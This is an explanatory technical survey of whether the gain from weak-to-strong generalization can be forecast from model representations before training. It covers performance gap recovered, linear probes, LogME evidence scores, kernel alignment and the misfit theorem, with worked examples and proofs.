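# Forecasting weak-to-strong generalization from model representations before training

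## What is the weak-to-strong gain, and what would count as forecasting it?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model, trained on the imperfect labels of a less capable one, ends up more accurate than the model that supplied the labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were interested in the problem that people may come to supervise AI systems whose work (a million lines of complicated code, in their example) is too hard for them to check. They could not yet study this problem directly, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the supervised system.

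The improvement varies widely. Some students recover nearly all the accuracy correct labels would have given them, others recover a tenth of it, and a few do worse than their teachers. Developers who rely on weak labels would like to know which outcome to expect before they pay for the training run, especially when they have no correct answers to grade the result against. Several research groups have tried to forecast the improvement from the teacher's and student's internal representations, which are the numbers each model computes between its input and its output.

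### The experiment

For a language task, Burns and colleagues split the labeled training data in half, keeping related items, such as two questions about the same passage, together. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor or teacher, on the first half with the true labels. Its predictions on the second half, kept as probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, became the weak labels. Next they fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the second half using only the weak labels. Finally they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the large model on true labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, which represents what the large model could do on the task under good supervision.

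The researchers then gave all three models the same test and graded it against true labels. They therefore used true labels to train the teacher, to train the ceiling model and to grade the test. Someone overseeing a system that outperforms people would lack true labels for the last two, at least on the hardest tasks.

The student is trained to reproduce the weak labels, including their errors, so it is not obvious that it should improve on its teacher. With unlimited data, it should in principle reproduce the labels perfectly and gain nothing. Burns and colleagues proposed that the student can improve because a large pretrained model already represents many tasks well, so the weak labels only have to identify the right concept, not teach it from scratch.

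### Gain and performance gap recovered

Two numbers summarize the outcome. The gain is the teacher's error minus the student's error, both measured against true labels. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, expresses the gain as a share of what was available:

PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The gain is 12 points, the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 points, and PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student matched its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on true labels. PGR can also fall outside this range. For example, it is negative when the student scores below its teacher and the ceiling model scores above the teacher.

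PGR is convenient for comparing tasks, but it is a ratio, so it is unstable when its denominator, the gap between teacher and ceiling, is small. A one-point error in the student's measured accuracy moves PGR by one divided by that gap in points, which is 0.05 for the 20-point gap above. If the teacher scores 78%, the student 79% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR is 0.5, and a one-point error in the student's score changes it to 0 or 1. Errors in the other two scores also matter. If the ceiling model had scored 81%, PGR would have been 0.33. One point of noise is not unusual. Burns and colleagues tested their chess models on 5,000 puzzles, and for a model that solves half of them, random variation in which puzzles were chosen is enough to give a standard error of about 0.7 points.

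Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing pairs of models that are far apart in performance. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues listed a substantial performance gap among their reasons for choosing their two models. This is sensible, but it leaves less evidence about close pairs. Anyone who grades a forecast against PGR should also report the gap, since even a perfect forecast would look poor on small-gap tasks.

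### How much there is to forecast

A forecast of PGR is useful because PGR varies widely between tasks and models. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, on three kinds of task. On 22 language datasets, PGR rose with the size of the student and was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best move, larger students recovered less of the gap for a given teacher. PGR there was close to zero with the smallest teachers, though it could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. On reward modeling, which means predicting which of several chatbot answers a person preferred, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Student size alone is a poor predictor of PGR, because increasing it raised PGR on the language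 tasks and lowered it on chess.

The gain also depends on the training method, so any forecast has to be for a stated method. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. On the language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

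EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, later confirmed the basic effect with openly available models, finding consistent gains on 21 language datasets with Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B. The figures for 2026 vary more than those for 2023. Wen and colleagues built three yes-or-no tasks (chat preference, math verification and coding verification) on which most standard methods reached a PGR of only about 0.2. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four published methods on the chat task and reached 0.23. A team of AI agents searching for better methods then reached 0.97. The agents could submit answers for scoring without limit, so the chat test set effectively became a tuning set. The tasks held out from the search are therefore a fairer measure. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, the best method scored 0.94 on math and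 0.47 on coding. The runner-up scored 0.75 on math but made performance on coding worse.

When Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' better methods to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, within the noise. The method relied on the base model's own preferences between pairs of answers, and they attributed the result to those preferences not being strong enough on the production data to correct the weak labels. They similarly attributed the runner-up method's failure on coding to the strong model's poor predictions there before any training. In both cases, the apparent cause could have been measured in advance.

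Other results from 2026 lie at both ends of the range. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a filter that keeps only the weak labels likely to be right. Students trained on the remaining labels matched, and sometimes exceeded, students trained on true labels in world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a 13-million-parameter language model supplied the labels used to train a 224-million-parameter model to classify text for data filtering. The larger model beat its teacher at classifying single tokens (words or pieces of words) but was consistently worse at classifying whole documents, so the sign of the gain depended on the unit of text.

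*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the gain depends partly on the student's internal state. Yao, Wang and colleagues took 154 saved snapshots of one 7-billion-parameter model and 317 of another, from early in pretraining to late, and trained each on labels from a weak teacher. Only the later snapshots beat the teacher, and the student's accuracy then leveled off and fluctuated. Within each series, the state pretraining had left the student in varied, while the architecture, task and method stayed the same.

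### Features, probes and kernels

To describe the pretrained model's state, researchers pass an input through the model without changing its weights and record the activations at some layer, usually a vector of several thousand numbers. These activations are called frozen features. A linear probe is a classifier or regression that predicts an answer from a weighted sum of these features. Fitting one takes little computation because the large model only has to process each input once. If a probe does well, the features already represent the concept in a form that a weighted sum can recover. Burns and colleagues used probes this way in 2023 as one measure of a concept's salience, meaning how easily it can be drawn out of the model.

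A kernel holds the same information in another form. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) defines the kernel as the table of inner products between the features of every pair of examples. An entry is large when the model represents the two inputs similarly and near zero when it represents them as unrelated.

The kernel determines which patterns in the labels a linear head can easily learn. Suppose the head is fitted by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on large weights. If K is the kernel and y the list of labels, the head's predictions on its training examples are K(K + λI)⁻¹y, where I is the identity matrix. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of values across those examples, and its eigenvalue μ is the strength of that pattern in the kernel. The head keeps a fraction μ/(μ + λ) of the labels' component along each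 eigenvector. With λ = 1, it keeps 90% of the component where μ = 9 and about 9% where μ = 0.1.

A student can beat its teacher this way if the true answers lie mostly along strong directions and the teacher's errors along weak ones, because it then keeps most of the truth and loses most of the errors. If the errors also lie along strong directions, the student learns them too. The teacher's accuracy does not determine which happens. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) constructs two cases in which the weak teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the large part of the teachers' error falls within what the student's features can represent.

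### Sorting the candidate forecasts

The quantities that researchers have proposed differ in whether they need true labels for the task, and in how early one can compute them.

| Earliest point of computation | With true labels | Without true labels |
|---|---|---|
| From frozen features alone | Kernel alignment: how far the true labels lie along the kernel's strong directions | Overlap between the kernels of teacher and student |
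| After fitting a linear model on the features | Probe accuracy; evidence scores, which rate how probable the labels are under a linear model | How well a probe on the student's features predicts the weak labels |
| After training the student | Gain and PGR themselves | Misfit: the average disagreement between the student and its weak labels |

Xue and colleagues' measure belongs in the upper right cell, which is the most useful to an overseer and the hardest to fill. One method that Wen and colleagues' agents found uses a score from the cell below. It rates each training example partly by whether a probe on the strong model's frozen features can predict the example's weak label, then trains on the higher-rated half. It reached a PGR of 0.75. The method uses the score to select data, and nobody has shown that the same score would predict PGR across tasks.

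If a forecast needs true labels, one could instead use those labels to train the strong model directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines an outperforming ratio to assess this alternative. It compares the student with the same strong model trained only on the few true labels available. When the ratio is below 1, direct training gives better results with fewer resources, so a forecast of the weak-to-strong gain is of little use.

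Forecasts without labels have a different weakness. Li and Cai describe two situations with identical inputs, teacher outputs and trained students. The gain is −1 in one and +3 in the other, because the true answers differ in a component that the unlabeled data doesn't reveal. No quantity computed without labels can distinguish the two situations, however much data it uses. Every forecast in the right-hand column therefore depends on an assumption about the true answers, which deserves as much scrutiny as the formula.

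A forecast must also be computed before the student is trained. Many theoretical papers study students that are linear heads on frozen features. Training such a student means fitting the head to the weak labels, so a score computed from the fitted head is not a forecast. The same score can be a forecast if the developer then trains the whole network. Misfit is measured after training, so it cannot save a training run, but it may help estimate a trained student's error when there are no labels to test it on, a problem Burns and colleagues left open in 2023.

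### What exactly the forecast is of

A forecast can predict the student's final error, its gain over the teacher or its PGR, and predicting one well does not guarantee predicting the others well. In the earlier example, a 60% teacher brought a student with a ceiling of 80% to 72%. Suppose a second teacher, at 74%, brings the same student to 77%. This student is better, but the gain is 3 points instead of 12 and the PGR is 0.5 instead of 0.6. A developer who picked teachers by predicted gain would choose the first teacher and get the worse student. Li and Cai prove more generally that, for linear students learning from a weighted mix of teachers, the mix with the largest gain can be arbitrarily worse than the best mix. They also distinguish between beating one's own teacher, beating the best available teacher and matching the student trained on true labels, and show that none of these implies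 another.

A study's design determines which targets it can test. Yao and colleagues held the teacher fixed and varied the student, so gain equals the student's accuracy minus a constant, and any measure correlates equally with both. Its correlation with PGR can differ, because each snapshot has its own ceiling. Xue and colleagues held the strong model fixed, varied the teachers and tried to predict the student's error. The ceiling is constant in that design, but a student may do well simply because its teacher was good, so a measure that only detects good teachers would still predict the student's error well.

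Comparing tasks is harder than comparing teachers. A score that tracks student accuracy across twenty datasets may only separate the easy datasets from the hard ones. Using gain instead of accuracy removes some of this effect, but if a teacher is already at 95%, the gain can be at most 5 points. PGR adjusts for that limit but has the instability described above. Ranking five teachers for one student on one task avoids most of these problems, because all five share the same ceiling and task difficulty. But a correct ranking doesn't show how well the students perform, and all five could still be worse than their teachers.

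## Do scores computed against the true labels forecast the gain?

Suppose a developer has true labels for a few hundred examples of a task and a weak supervisor that could label the rest. Before training the strong model, the developer could check how well its frozen features represent the true answers. This idea follows from Burns and colleagues' proposal that students improve because they already represent the task well.

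Scoring the student's features against the true labels takes little compute and gives a fair idea of the strong ceiling. It is a much poorer guide to the gain because it leaves out the weak labels. For a given student and task, the score is the same for every teacher, but the student can end up with very different results after training on labels from two equally accurate teachers.

### Three scores on the frozen features

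The simplest score is the held-out accuracy of a linear probe fitted to the true labels. The probe predicts "yes" when wᵀf + b is positive, where f is the example's feature vector and w and b are the fitted weights and offset. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes this accuracy as a measure of whether the relevant structure is linearly accessible, regardless of whether the full network uses it. The model may therefore have the information even when the score is low.

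Evidence scores take a different approach. You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, wanted to choose among pretrained models without fine-tuning each one. They considered scoring a model by how well the best linear head fits the labels, but such a fit can look good simply because the head has overfitted. They instead averaged over all possible heads:

p(y | F) = ∫ p(y | F, w) p(w) dw

Here F is the table of features, y is the list of labels and w is the head's weights. The weights have a Gaussian prior with variance 1/α, and each label equals the weighted sum of the features plus Gaussian noise with variance 1/β. The resulting p(y | F) is the evidence, or marginal likelihood. LogME is its logarithm at the values of α and β that maximize it, divided by the number of examples. It measures how likely the labels would be if a random linear rule on these features had produced them. For a classification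 task, You and colleagues turn each class into a column of zeros and ones, score each column and average the scores.

The third score, kernel-target alignment, needs no fitting. It compares the kernel K with an ideal kernel, yyᵀ, whose entries are positive when two examples have the same label and negative when they have opposite labels. *Insights from Classifying Visual Concepts with Multiple Kernel Learning* (2011) gives the general formula, which in this case becomes:

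alignment = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²)

The norm ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. The alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, so it is 1 if they are proportional. Researchers usually center the features first by subtracting their average, because a large component shared by all examples would otherwise affect the score without helping to separate the classes. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) includes this centering in the definition of alignment. If the classes differ in size, the label values also need adjusting, to 1/n₊ for the n₊ positive examples and −1/n₋ for the n₋ negative ones.

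These scores have more in common than their definitions suggest. Let μᵢ be the eigenvalues of K, and let cᵢ be the component of the labels along the i-th eigenvector. Then:

alignment = Σ μᵢcᵢ² / (√(Σ μᵢ²) · Σ cᵢ²)

log evidence = −½ Σ [cᵢ² / (μᵢ/α + 1/β) + log(μᵢ/α + 1/β)] − (n/2) log 2π

For labels of a given size, both scores go up as a larger share of the labels lies along directions with large eigenvalues. Probe accuracy has no such formula, but a ridge probe also works best when the labels lie along those directions. All three scores measure how the true labels line up with the strong model's features, but they can still rank models differently because they weight the directions differently and only probe accuracy uses held-out examples.

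### What the scores do forecast

Evidence scores have predicted well how a model will do after fine-tuning on true labels. Kaichao You and colleagues fine-tuned ten image models on nine classification datasets, searching over learning rates and weight decay for each, and compared the accuracies with the LogME scores. They measured agreement with a weighted version of Kendall's τ, which depends on how often two rankings put a pair of models in the same order. It was about 0.5 on the worst dataset and 0.7 or 0.8 on most. For the unweighted version, 0.5 means that the model with the higher score is the better one in 75% of pairs. On language tasks, they compared eight models using accuracies that Hugging Face had already published, and LogME ranked the models perfectly on three of seven tasks.

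LogME was much faster than fine-tuning. For one image model on one dataset, fine-tuning with the search took 161,000 seconds, almost two days, and LogME took 50 seconds. For a language model, fine-tuning took 28 hours and LogME took 19 minutes, nearly all of it used for extracting the features.

Theory gives a reason to expect results like these, at least for kernel methods. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020) measures alignment as the share of the target's power (the sum of its squared components) that lies in the kernel's top ρ directions. If one target has a higher share than another for every ρ, kernel regression learns it with lower relative error at every sample size. At a given sample size, the error depends only on these shares, the eigenvalues and a noise parameter. The noise parameter can represent random mistakes in the labels,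 but not a teacher that is consistently wrong about a particular kind of example.

All of this concerns the strong ceiling. No one seems to have published a test of LogME, any other evidence score, or kernel-target alignment against PGR. A forecast of the ceiling is still useful. If the teacher scores 60% and the forecast ceiling is 62%, there is little to gain from weak-to-strong training however well it works, while a forecast of 85% leaves 25 points available. But the developer can't tell from the forecast how many of those points the student will recover.

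A small experiment from 2023 shows that scores computed against the true labels do not always track the gain. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to label images, then trained linear students on those labels using frozen features from two newer models that had learned from images without class labels. Because the students were linear, the probe trained on the true labels was also the strong ceiling.

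| Student's features | AlexNet (teacher) | True-label probe (ceiling) | Student | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 63.7% | 60.7% | 4.1 points | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 74.9% | 64.2% | 7.6 points | 0.42 |

The model with the better probe gained more but recovered a smaller share of the available gain. Two students are too few to establish a trend, but the smaller share is partly due to how PGR is calculated. The ceiling is in the denominator, so a better probe score lowers PGR unless the student's accuracy rises enough to offset it. Choosing the model with the better probe would have given a developer the more accurate student here, but using the probe to forecast PGR would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

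### The 2023 probe experiment

Burns and colleagues also used probes to study salience in language models. They compared several kinds of training by their average accuracy on a subset of the language tasks. Linear probes fitted to true labels on the strong model's final activations scored 72%, while fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%, so the probes understated what the model could do by ten points. *Two Speeds of Learning* gives a general reason for such gaps. Probe accuracy matches the network's accuracy when training leaves the features essentially fixed, but the two can differ when the network learns new features.

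The researchers fine-tuned the strong model on weak labels, then used true labels to train a new probe on the fine-tuned model's activations. This probe scored 78%, which closes 60% of the gap between 72% and 82% and is noticeably better than the fine-tuned model's own answers. Training on the weak labels had therefore made the true answers easier to read from the activations.

This is good evidence that weak labels can bring out a concept, but it doesn't show that probe accuracy forecasts PGR. The 78% figure is available only after the student is trained, and the 72% figure, though available beforehand, is an average across tasks. Two tasks with probe accuracies of 62% and 82% would average 72% whichever one had the higher PGR. Testing the forecast would require correlating probe accuracy with PGR across tasks, and Burns and colleagues did not report that correlation.

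### A correlation across checkpoints

Yao and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test. They trained linear probes on the true labels, using the same pretraining snapshots on which they had run weak-to-strong training. For each snapshot, they recorded the final-layer activations at the last token of each text, fitted the probe to four fifths of the examples and tested it on the rest. They then correlated probe accuracy with the student's accuracy over the first 50 snapshots. For comparison, they also correlated the student's accuracy with evaluation loss, a standard measure of pretraining progress.

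| Model and dataset | R², probe | R², loss | Rank correlation, probe | Rank correlation, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.76 | −0.62 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.66 | −0.49 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.39 | −0.47 |

R² is the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit explains. The loss correlations are negative because a lower loss is better. Yao and colleagues concluded that probes are substantially more predictive than loss, and suggested that developers could use such measures to estimate in advance whether weak-to-strong training will work. The conclusion about probes is clearly right for Pythia but less clear for OLMo, where loss has a marginally higher R² for helpfulness and a stronger rank correlation for harmlessness.

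Because the teacher was the same throughout, these are also correlations with the gain. They are the best evidence so far that a true-label probe can forecast the gain, but for several reasons the result may not apply to other cases.

The first 50 snapshots include the period when the model learns much of the task, starting from almost nothing, so many measures of progress would rise along with the student's accuracy. Later, probe accuracy and student accuracy both level off and fluctuate. A developer choosing among finished models would need a score that still predicts student accuracy at that stage, but Yao and colleagues gave no correlations for the later snapshots.

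The probe and the student were also similar. Yao and colleagues reported accuracy for a linear head on a frozen backbone, so both were linear classifiers using features of the same snapshot, with the student trained on weak labels and the probe on true ones. It would be surprising if their accuracies were unrelated. If the student's whole network changed during training, its accuracy might track the probe's less closely.

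Nothing definite about PGR follows from the correlations either. Suppose the student recovered exactly half the gap at every snapshot. Its accuracy would then correlate perfectly with the ceiling, which here is roughly the probe accuracy, but PGR would always be 0.5, so there would be no variation in it to forecast.

Finally, the comparison covers snapshots of one model on one task, but developers often need to compare tasks. No published study seems to correlate probe accuracy with PGR across tasks. Two groups had much of what such a study needs. One of them, EleutherAI, trained weak-to-strong students and fitted probes on 21 datasets, but it fitted the probes to weak labels and didn't report how the probes related to PGR.

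The second group, Mallen and Belrose (2024), studied how to divide a labeling budget between weak and true labels. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, they trained a strong model first on weak labels and then on true ones, varying the number of each. Putting two weakly labeled examples in the prompt during training raised accuracy by up to 5 points at the same labeling cost. They suggested that the prompt made the task more salient in the model's activations, which is plausible, but they didn't measure salience. Fitting a true-label probe with and without the prompt on each task would have tested this explanation and shown whether probe accuracy changes along with the trained model's accuracy.

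Their main result helps show when a true-label forecast is worth making. When true labels cost ten times as much as weak ones, the best strategy, averaged over five tasks, was to buy only weak labels with a budget worth 64 true labels or less, some of each with a budget worth roughly 256 to 1,024, and only true labels above that. Weak labels therefore help at budgets that leave few true labels for a probe. If a developer sets aside 250 true labels for testing and the probe gets 75% of them right, the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a salient concept from an obscure one, but not to rank tasks whose probe accuracies are close. The developer can still use the same labels for training afterwards.

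### Why the true labels aren't enough

For a linear student, it is possible to write down exactly what these scores leave out. For the ridge head described earlier, write S for the smoothing matrix K(K + λI)⁻¹. Let y be the true labels and e the teacher's errors, so the weak labels are y + e. The student predicts S(y + e). Subtracting the truth gives the student's own error, or residual:

S(y + e) − y = Se − (I − S)y

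The term (I − S)y is the part of the true labels that the head fails to reproduce even when it trains on them. Its squared size is the ceiling's error. The term Se is the part of the teacher's error that remains in the student after smoothing. Probe accuracy, evidence and alignment all describe how the kernel treats y, so they can help forecast (I − S)y but contain no information about Se.

Li and Cai prove the same identity for average error over all inputs and for any learner whose predictions are linear in its labels. The result covers ridge regression and early-stopped gradient descent started from zero, provided their settings don't depend on the labels, but it doesn't cover fine-tuning a whole network.

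A small invented example shows how much the missing term matters. Suppose there are only two directions, and S keeps 0.9 of the first and 0.1 of the second. With λ = 1, the eigenvalues are 9 and 1/9. The truth is (1, 0), which lies entirely along the strong direction, so its alignment with the kernel, without centering, is 1.00 to two decimal places. Training on true labels gives (0.9, 0), a squared error of 0.01. The teachers in this example all have errors of size 0.5, and so a squared error of 0.25, but their errors lie in different directions. PGR here uses squared error in place of accuracy, so it is the teacher's error minus the student's, divided by 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24.

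| Teacher's error | Student's residual | Student's squared error | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5) | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.0125 | 0.2375 | 0.99 |
| (0.5, 0) | (0.35, 0) | 0.1225 | 0.1275 | 0.53 |
| (−0.5, 0) | (−0.55, 0) | 0.3025 | −0.0525 | −0.22 |

Every score computed from the student's features and the true labels is identical in the three rows, and so is the teacher's squared error, yet PGR ranges from nearly perfect to negative. In the first row, the teacher's error lies along the weak direction, so the student removes most of it. In the other two rows, the error lies along the strong direction, and the student keeps 90% of it. Those two rows differ because the ridge penalty pulls the student's answer below the truth, so an upward error partly cancels this shrinkage and a downward error adds to it.

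The example is artificial in that the weak labels in the last two rows are stretched or shrunken copies of the truth, so a classifier that used only their signs would make no mistakes. Real models have many strong directions, and a teacher's errors can lie along ones unrelated to the truth. If we add a third direction, also with S = 0.9, and put the whole error there, the student has a squared error of 0.01 + 0.2025 = 0.2125 and a PGR of 0.16.

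Expanding the square shows how each part contributes to PGR. Write A for the ceiling's squared error, ‖(I − S)y‖². Then:

PGR = 1 − [‖Se‖² − 2⟨Se, (I − S)y⟩] / (‖e‖² − A)

Here ⟨ , ⟩ is an inner product. Every term that moves PGR away from 1 contains Se, so if the smoothing removes the teacher's errors completely (Se = 0), PGR is 1 however badly the features represent the truth, as long as the ceiling is better than the teacher. A strongly salient concept is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high PGR. Salience matters more for the gain, which can't exceed ‖e‖² − A when the inner product is zero.

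When the inner product isn't zero, a student can beat the ceiling. In the two-direction example, a teacher's error of (1/9, 0) exactly cancels the shrinkage, so the student has no error.

Li and Cai show that adding the teacher's accuracy to a true-label score is not enough to forecast the gain. They consider a student that keeps some directions completely and discards the rest, so the inner product is zero. Given only the ceiling's error A and the teacher's error ‖e‖², the student's error can be any value from A to A + ‖e‖². With the example's values of 0.01 and 0.25, PGR can be anywhere from −0.04 to 1. Whenever A is above zero but below the teacher's error, one cannot tell from these two errors whether the student will beat its teacher.

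A related split appears in *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of linear students trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example. The paper bounds the student's error by the sum of the mismatch between the features and the target, the noise inherited from the teacher, and the student's own optimization error. Gradient descent learns directions with large eigenvalues first and has barely learned the others when training stops, so it filters the labels much as ridge regression does. In this analysis, the weak-to-strong gain comes from filtering out the noise that the teacher picked up in its own training.

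### How much depends on the kind of error

True-label scores would be more useful if weak errors behaved like random noise. If errors were independent across examples and had the same variance, the student would inherit, on average, a fraction tr(S²)/n of the teacher's squared error, where n is the number of training examples and tr(S²) is the sum of S's squared eigenvalues. With 10,000 examples and a head that keeps 100 directions and drops the rest, that fraction is 1%. The student's error would then be almost the same as the ceiling's, so a forecast of the ceiling would work equally well for the student. But PGR would also be close to 1 on every task with a reasonable gap, which researchers do not observe.

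In 2023 Burns and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two kinds of error. They extracted features for SciQ, a set of science questions, from one mid-sized model. The student was a linear probe on all the features, and the teachers were linear probes restricted to the first k of them. The student could therefore copy any of its teachers exactly, and it did not substantially improve on them. They then made artificial teachers with the same accuracies by flipping true labels at random. The same student, using the same features, became much more accurate than these labels. (Random flips also pull the average label toward zero, but that doesn't change which answer the student scores higher.) They also added random flips to the labels from the 300-feature teacher. The student came close to the accuracy that this teacher had before the flips, so it had removed most of the noise and kept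 most of the systematic error.

A true-label probe on the student's features would give the same score in all of these cases, whether the student merely copied its teacher or far surpassed it.

Burns and colleagues found similar differences when they fine-tuned whole models. For each language dataset, they made several sets of weak labels that were as accurate as a real weak model's labels but had different mistakes, such as wrong answers on the longest questions, the shortest, or those the strong ceiling model was least sure about. PGR varied widely between sets. In an extreme test, they added to every question a sentence that revealed the weak model's answer. This made the teacher trivial to imitate without removing any information about the true answers, and average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

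Real teachers fall between these extremes. In the main experiments, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so the students must have copied some of the mistakes. How many they copy depends on both the teacher and the student, which explains why a score for the student alone forecasts the gain poorly.

### Comparing the truth with the errors

A better forecast would compare how the strong model's kernel treats the truth with how it treats the teacher's errors. EleutherAI's 2024 interpretation of salience leads to the same comparison. It treats the pretrained model's tendencies as a Bayesian prior, meaning its beliefs before seeing the data. The weak labels fit the teacher's flawed rule better than they fit the truth, since the flawed rule produced them. The student can still favor the truth if its prior favors the truth strongly enough to outweigh that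 better fit. On this view, the truth's salience relative to the teacher's rule matters more than its absolute salience.

Evidence scores could quantify that advantage, since they measure how probable a set of labels is under a prior on linear heads. The measure would be the log evidence of the true labels minus that of the weak labels. With α and β both set to 1 in the example above, the difference is 0.11 for the teacher whose student reached a PGR of 0.99, 0.06 for the 0.53 case, 0.01 for the 0.16 case and −0.04 for the −0.22 case. The differences rank the cases in the same order as PGR, but four invented cases prove very little. With α and β fixed, evidence is also higher for labels close to zero, so a fair test would have to put the two sets of labels on the same scale. No one appears to have tested this comparison on real models.

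A more direct option is to run the whole weak-to-strong experiment with linear heads. The developer fits one probe to the weak labels and another to the true labels, tests both on held-out true labels, and uses the linear student's PGR to forecast the PGR of the fully trained student. This accounts for both Se and (I − S)y, and still takes little compute.

The evidence is mixed. When Burns and colleagues repeated their language experiments with linear probes in place of fine-tuning, they saw qualitatively similar results. They found the probes reliable enough for trying out ideas quickly, and both the confidence loss and a method that trains a series of progressively larger models first showed promise in the probe experiments. EleutherAI had less success with two kinds of probe, which it fitted to the weak labels using activations from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B. One was logistic regression,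 and the other was a nearest-neighbor method that averages the weak labels of the 50 most similar examples. On many datasets the probes did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, although they occasionally beat it. Using them to correct the weak labels, or to discard the 10% they disagreed with most, didn't help either.

A probe with poor accuracy could still give a useful forecast. A linear student could do worse than the fine-tuned student on every dataset, yet both could do best on the same datasets. EleutherAI measured the PGR of both kinds of student on its 21 datasets, so correlating the two sets of numbers would be an easy first test.

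## Does the student's misfit with its teacher measure the gain?

A score computed from the student's features and the true labels forecasts the gain poorly because it doesn't use the weak labels. Misfit measures how much the trained student differs from the weak labels, so it can be computed without true labels. For squared loss, it is the average squared difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's on the same inputs. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, under certain conditions, the gain is at least as large as the misfit.

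If this result is reliable, a developer could use it to find the minimum gain without any true labels. Its reliability depends mainly on whether the student's features can express the true answers. If they can, whatever the student fails to reproduce from its teacher is error, so leaving it out improves the student. Otherwise, the student may also fail to reproduce some of what the teacher got right, and it can do worse than its teacher with the same misfit.

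The result is consistent with what Burns and colleagues found when they varied the weak labels, although they used classification tasks, which this theorem doesn't cover. Their students gained almost nothing from labels that were trivial to imitate, which leave little room for misfit, and a great deal from randomly flipped labels.

### The theorem and its proof

Write f for the true answers, g for the teacher's outputs and s for the trained student's outputs. Each is a function of the input, but we can picture it as a point with one coordinate for every possible input. The squared distance ‖a − b‖² between two points is then the average squared difference between the two functions' outputs. In this notation the weak error is ‖g − f‖², the student's error is ‖s − f‖² and the misfit is ‖s − g‖². The theorem is:

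‖s − f‖² ≤ ‖g − f‖² − ‖s − g‖²

So the student's error is at most the weak error minus the misfit.

The student in this theorem trains only a head on frozen features. Let V be the set of all functions it can produce with different heads. V must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in V is also in V. Linear heads satisfy this because averaging the weights of two heads averages their outputs. The task must also be realizable, meaning that f is in V. The last condition is that s is the function in V closest to g, which assumes perfect optimization and unlimited weak labels. The theorem places no condition on the teacher. It still holds when the true labels contain random noise, because f is the average answer to each input and the noise adds the same amount to both models' errors.

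The proof starts by going from the truth to the teacher by way of the student: g − f = (g − s) + (s − f). Squaring both sides gives

‖g − f‖² = ‖g − s‖² + ‖s − f‖² + 2⟨g − s, s − f⟩

where ⟨a, b⟩ is the average product of two functions' outputs. The weak error therefore equals the misfit plus the student's error plus a cross term. The theorem follows if the cross term is never negative.

Now move the student a small fraction t of the way toward the truth, to the point s + t(f − s). This point is a weighted average of s and f. Both are in V, and V is convex, so the new point is in V as well. But s is the closest point in V to g, so the new point can't be any closer:

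‖g − s − t(f − s)‖² ≥ ‖g − s‖²

Expanding the left side and canceling ‖g − s‖² leaves

2t⟨g − s, s − f⟩ + t²‖f − s‖² ≥ 0

Dividing by 2t gives ⟨g − s, s − f⟩ ≥ −(t/2)‖f − s‖². This holds for every t between 0 and 1, and the right side goes to zero as t does, so the cross term cannot be negative. Geometrically, s is the projection of g onto V, and the triangle joining teacher, student and truth has an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student.

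When the heads are linear and their weights are unrestricted, the student can also move directly away from the truth and stay in V. The same argument with a negative t shows that the cross term can't be positive, so it is zero and the gain equals the misfit exactly. The gain can exceed the misfit only when V has an edge. For example, suppose the student can produce only points (x, 0) with x between 0 and 1, the truth is (0.5, 0) and the teacher outputs (1.5, 1). The student's closest point to the teacher's output is (1, 0). The teacher's error is 2 and the student's is 0.25, so the gain is 1.75, while the misfit is 1.25.

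### Limited data and imperfect features

No real task meets these conditions exactly. Charikar and colleagues therefore prove a second version, for a student that sees n weakly labeled examples and whose best possible head has an error of ε on the true answers. If all outputs are bounded, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

student's error ≤ weak error − misfit + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^¼) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^¼)

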